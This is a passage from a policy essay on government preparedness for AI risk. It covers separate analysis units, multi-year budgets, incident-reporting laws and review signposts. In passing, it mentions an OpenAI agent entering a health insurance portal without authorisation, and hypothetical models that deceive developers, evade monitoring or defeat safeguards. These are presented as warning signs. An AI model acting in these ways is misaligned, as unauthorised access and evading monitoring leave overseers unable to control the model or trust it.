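When every scenario counts equally, listing more biological attacks gives them more weight, so the laboratory ranks above the shutdown power although nothing about the world has changed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention an American precedent, a national list of capabilities based on 15 scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Varying the scenarios deliberately makes such a bias easier to see, but someone still has to decide which scenarios belong on the list.

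The method's best practical result is that the lead agency comes first on both lists. Naming one for each kind of crisis costs little, and a government can do it before settling any argument about probabilities. But a finance minister choosing between expensive capabilities, such as a laboratory and a team of AI testers, has to ask which danger is more likely or more serious.

### Separate units and longer budgets

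A separate unit is the most direct remedy if urgent tasks keep taking staff from long-range work. Its managers can refuse to lend analysts, and its budget shows when analysts are moved to other work. The earlier queue example shows the benefit and the drawback. Suppose the team assigns a quarter of its staff to a unit that does only long-range tasks, and the unit and the rest of the team each work at a speed proportional to their size.

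| Urgent work, as a share of the whole team's capacity | Wait for long-range work, one team | Wait for long-range work, separate unit | Wait for urgent work, one team | Wait for urgent work after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 weeks | 16 weeks | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 70% | 30 weeks | 16 weeks | 3 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 75% | 76 weeks | 16 weeks | 3.8 weeks | Grows without limit |

Separating long-range from urgent work slows both when the team is not very busy, because idle analysts in one part cannot help the other. As urgent work increases, the wait for long-range work stays at 16 weeks instead of rising to 76. But ministers then wait far longer for urgent papers, so they have a strong reason to end the separation. A protected unit therefore needs either extra staff for urgent work or a minister who will tolerate the delay.

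AISI is the most encouraging example. Ian Hogarth told Transformer that the British government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so it could act like "great startups within government". But AISI had unusual access to ministers, whereas CAISI had little influence on the decision to block Anthropic's models. Gabbard's closure of the Strategic Futures Group shows another danger of separate teams, which is that a leader can close them without disrupting the daily briefings that other officials depend on.

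A unit could reduce its isolation by accepting urgent requests up to a fixed limit, perhaps a tenth of its time. Its analysts would then meet the officials who might one day need their long-range work. The limit would have to hold during the first real crisis, when a minister would most want to break it.

Budgets that last several years also help, because engineers are more likely to join a team that will still exist in three years. AISI's four-year settlement provides some of that security. But a long budget can also preserve old mistakes. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's admission that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU* reports that the Commission also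 said an earlier 5% staff cut had limited its response to urgent needs. The Commission wants 2,500 more computing specialists across the EU's institutions in the budget for 2028 to 2034.

### What companies must report

Disclosure laws give governments information that only the developers have. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can demand technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on a model. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the office.

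California's SB 53 has required developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which outsiders could not otherwise test. New York's RAISE Act will require developers from 1 January 2027 to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened.

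These laws may miss important warnings. California's definition of an incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic harm. In Australia, an OpenAI agent entered a health insurance portal without hurting anyone. Under California's definition, that might not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Even if California received a report on time, it would help Australia only if someone passed it on.

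Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws rest on the assumption that a government can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. If a company reports that a model evaded its monitoring, engineers have to study the records and try to reproduce the behaviour. Lawyers may have to demand missing documents, and someone must warn other possible victims. A state emergency office without such staff would have to send the reports to a body like CAISI, which has few staff to spare.

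Negele and colleagues suggest another way to inform leaders. They found that European governments had limited awareness of progress in frontier AI, and they want the Commission's president to order a major report on preparing for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A single report would cost much less than a permanent team and could bring the subject to leaders' attention, but it would soon be out of date. Their own study used nothing published after November 2025, so it could not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced five months later.

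### When protection should end

If AI turns out to be less dangerous than its critics fear, protected posts could keep engineers from a hospital or cyber defence agency that needs them more. The people in those posts would also have an incentive to find new dangers. Governments can be slow to correct such mistakes. According to Mengesha and colleagues, American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape the country's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

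A review date would limit the waste. For example, a law could fund a unit for four years and require independent experts to examine it in the third year. Sunak's government set a simpler condition for AISI, which had to show that it still needed the money to keep its long-term funding. Mengesha and colleagues recommend also reviewing plans whenever events cross "signposts" agreed in advance, but they do not say what should trigger new spending.

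One sign that a government could cut its testing staff might be that two successive generations of models give criminals no dangerous help beyond what they could get elsewhere. The tests would have to be good enough to find such help. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the tests never raise false alarms. If they detect the ability 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has it to about 5%. If they detect it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 17%, so a clean result would give the government little reason to cut staff.

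The government should add staff when other signposts appear, such as an AI agent entering an outside system without instructions or a model defeating safeguards that stopped earlier ones. It should set these thresholds before test results arrive, because officials under pressure could otherwise explain away almost any result they disliked.

The law also has to specify what happens if nobody completes the review. If funding stops, opponents can close the unit by doing nothing, and engineers will start looking for other jobs a year beforehand. If funding continues in full, the unit's supporters have little reason to allow a review. A gradual reduction, perhaps by a quarter each year, would give both sides a reason to finish it.
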